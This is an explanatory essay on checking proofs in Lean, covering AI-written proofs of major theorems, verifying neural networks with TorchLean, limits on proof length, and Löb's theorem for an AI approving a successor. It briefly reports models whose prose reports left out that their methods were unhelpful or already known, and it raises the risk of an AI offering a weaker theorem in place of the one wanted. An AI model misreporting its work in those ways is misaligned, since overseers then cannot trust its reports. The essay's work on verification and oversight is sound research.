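The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a new result rather than a translation, and it received unusually thorough checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, but it only ran programs that others could run too, so no one has to rely on its opinion of the proof. According to the Lean community blog, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. The checkers read this file instead of the original code, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with them.

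The two proofs differ in who wrote the specification. People had already put the statement of the Riemann hypothesis into Lean's main library, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the agents proved it.

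That is real evidence, but it does not rule out every mistake. If a definition were too narrow and left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and so unprovable. If a definition were too broad, the theorem might still be provable but would be weaker than mathematicians think. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI remarkably good at proving theorems but warn that a badly managed rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

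### Neural networks in Lean

To prove something about a network in Lean, you first have to define the network in Lean. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this. Network verifiers usually work on an exported copy of a network, and the conversion can introduce small changes, such as in how the network handles the edges of an image. A proof may then be valid for the copy but not for the network that people use. TorchLean uses the same definition to train the network, run it and prove things about it.

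TorchLean can also check the work of outside verifiers, whose bugs would otherwise go unnoticed. Bounding a network's output with straight lines, as α,β-CROWN does, requires a long search for good slopes. Once these are found, a checker only has to confirm that the lines are valid and recalculate the bound. George and colleagues have Lean do this, so even if a faulty verifier fails to produce a valid proof, Lean won't accept a false one. They also proved that TorchLean correctly calculates how the output of the networks it supports responds to small changes, which training needs to adjust the weights.

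These proofs do not cover the fast code that runs networks on graphics processors, as George and colleagues state. A theorem about the network as defined in Lean therefore does not automatically cover every calculation on the actual hardware.

Other projects prove more general facts. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) deals with two older types of network. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) presents five Lean-checked results about a method for training networks to represent their surroundings. These proofs take several standard mathematical results as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, because proving them or fitting them to the argument would have taken a lot of extra work. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof therefore has to check its axioms as well as its conclusion. A theorem about a training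 method also does not establish whether a particular network, trained on real data, meets the theorem's assumptions.

None of these projects has an AI prove a property of its own weights. But they supply much of what such a proof would need: a formal definition of the network, a way to state the property, and a checker that lets readers verify the proof without trusting its author.

### What cheap proofs leave undone

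Axiom's agents produced about 1.8 million lines a day, so writing a long but routine proof about a network is no longer much of an obstacle. Gross and colleagues had to work out by hand how to turn their interpretation of a small network into a proof, and AI could plausibly take over much of that work. Checking long proofs still takes large computers. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

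Writing the specification remains difficult, especially for properties such as a model's awareness that it is being tested. Even in mathematics, where experts agree on what a conjecture means, stating it can take a lot of code. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry that took more than 10,000 lines on top of the main library to state in Lean.

It also matters that people set the specification before the AI starts, because an AI that could choose what to prove might offer a true theorem that sounds like the one they wanted but is much weaker. Owen and Bye saw something similar in models' prose reports, which avoided direct falsehoods but left out that the models' methods were unhelpful or already known. In the Riemann proof, the comparison with Mathlib's statement would have exposed such a substitution.

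Writing proofs quickly does not help if every proof is too long. If a proof needed one line for each of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases that 300 unstable neurons can create, Axiom's agents would take about 10⁸⁴ days to write it.

Some networks may obey a rule without there being any short proof that they do. If a network breaks a rule, an input on which it goes wrong is a short proof of that. Katz and colleagues showed that questions about ReLU networks are as hard as a large family of logical puzzles. If there were always a reasonably short proof that a network obeys a rule when it does, then every unsolvable puzzle in that family would have a short proof that it has no solution, which most computer scientists doubt. This result concerns the worst case, and verifiers have proved plenty of claims about real networks, but where no short proof exists, a more skilful AI prover could not find one.

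Interaction might help with the proof's length. Amit and colleagues note that interactive proofs exist for any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need a very long time. A computer can go through a network's cases one by one within that limit, since it can reuse the same memory for each case. Checking the proof could then be quick, but the AI supplying the answers might still need to do an astronomical amount of computation.

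### Löb's theorem

Logic also limits what an AI can prove about itself, but the limit is narrower than people often think and does not rule out such proofs. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) warns that Gödel's incompleteness theorem restricts a verifier that checks itself, and that an error in the verifier could make it wrongly declare itself correct. The possibility of such an error is a good reason to use a separate checker.

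The clearest way to see this is through Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's result that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. Take any statement P. If the system can prove

"if P is provable, then P",

then it can already prove P.

A consistent system cannot prove the false statement 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" either. It therefore cannot prove the general rule that whatever it proves is true.

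The argument for the theorem uses a statement L that refers to itself:

L = "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and by combining this fact with L it can prove P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
3. This is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
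4. Since L is provable, step 2 gives P.

None of this stops an AI from proving a particular property of its own weights. For example, max(0, 2x − 1) lies between 0 and 1 whenever x does. This theorem is about the numbers 2 and −1, not about what is provable. If a network with those weights could write proofs, it could prove this theorem, and Lean would accept the proof as it would from a person. A network with a trillion weights would need a far longer statement and probably a far harder proof, but Löb's theorem still wouldn't be an obstacle.

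Once a system has proved P, it can also prove "if P is provable, then P", which follows immediately from P. It cannot prove this in advance for all its future results.

People can also prove that a checker is reliable, as long as they assume something beyond the logic it checks. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. According to the Lean community blog, these proofs are relative to set theory, so they depend on set theory being sound. A chain of such proofs always ends in an assumption, and most mathematicians already accept set theory.

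Löb's theorem matters if an AI has to approve a successor in advance. Suppose the successor acts only after proving that an action is safe. To conclude that all the successor's actions will be safe, the first AI has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the first AI cannot prove this within that system. People who already trust the system can avoid the problem by requiring a separate checker to confirm each proof before the successor acts.
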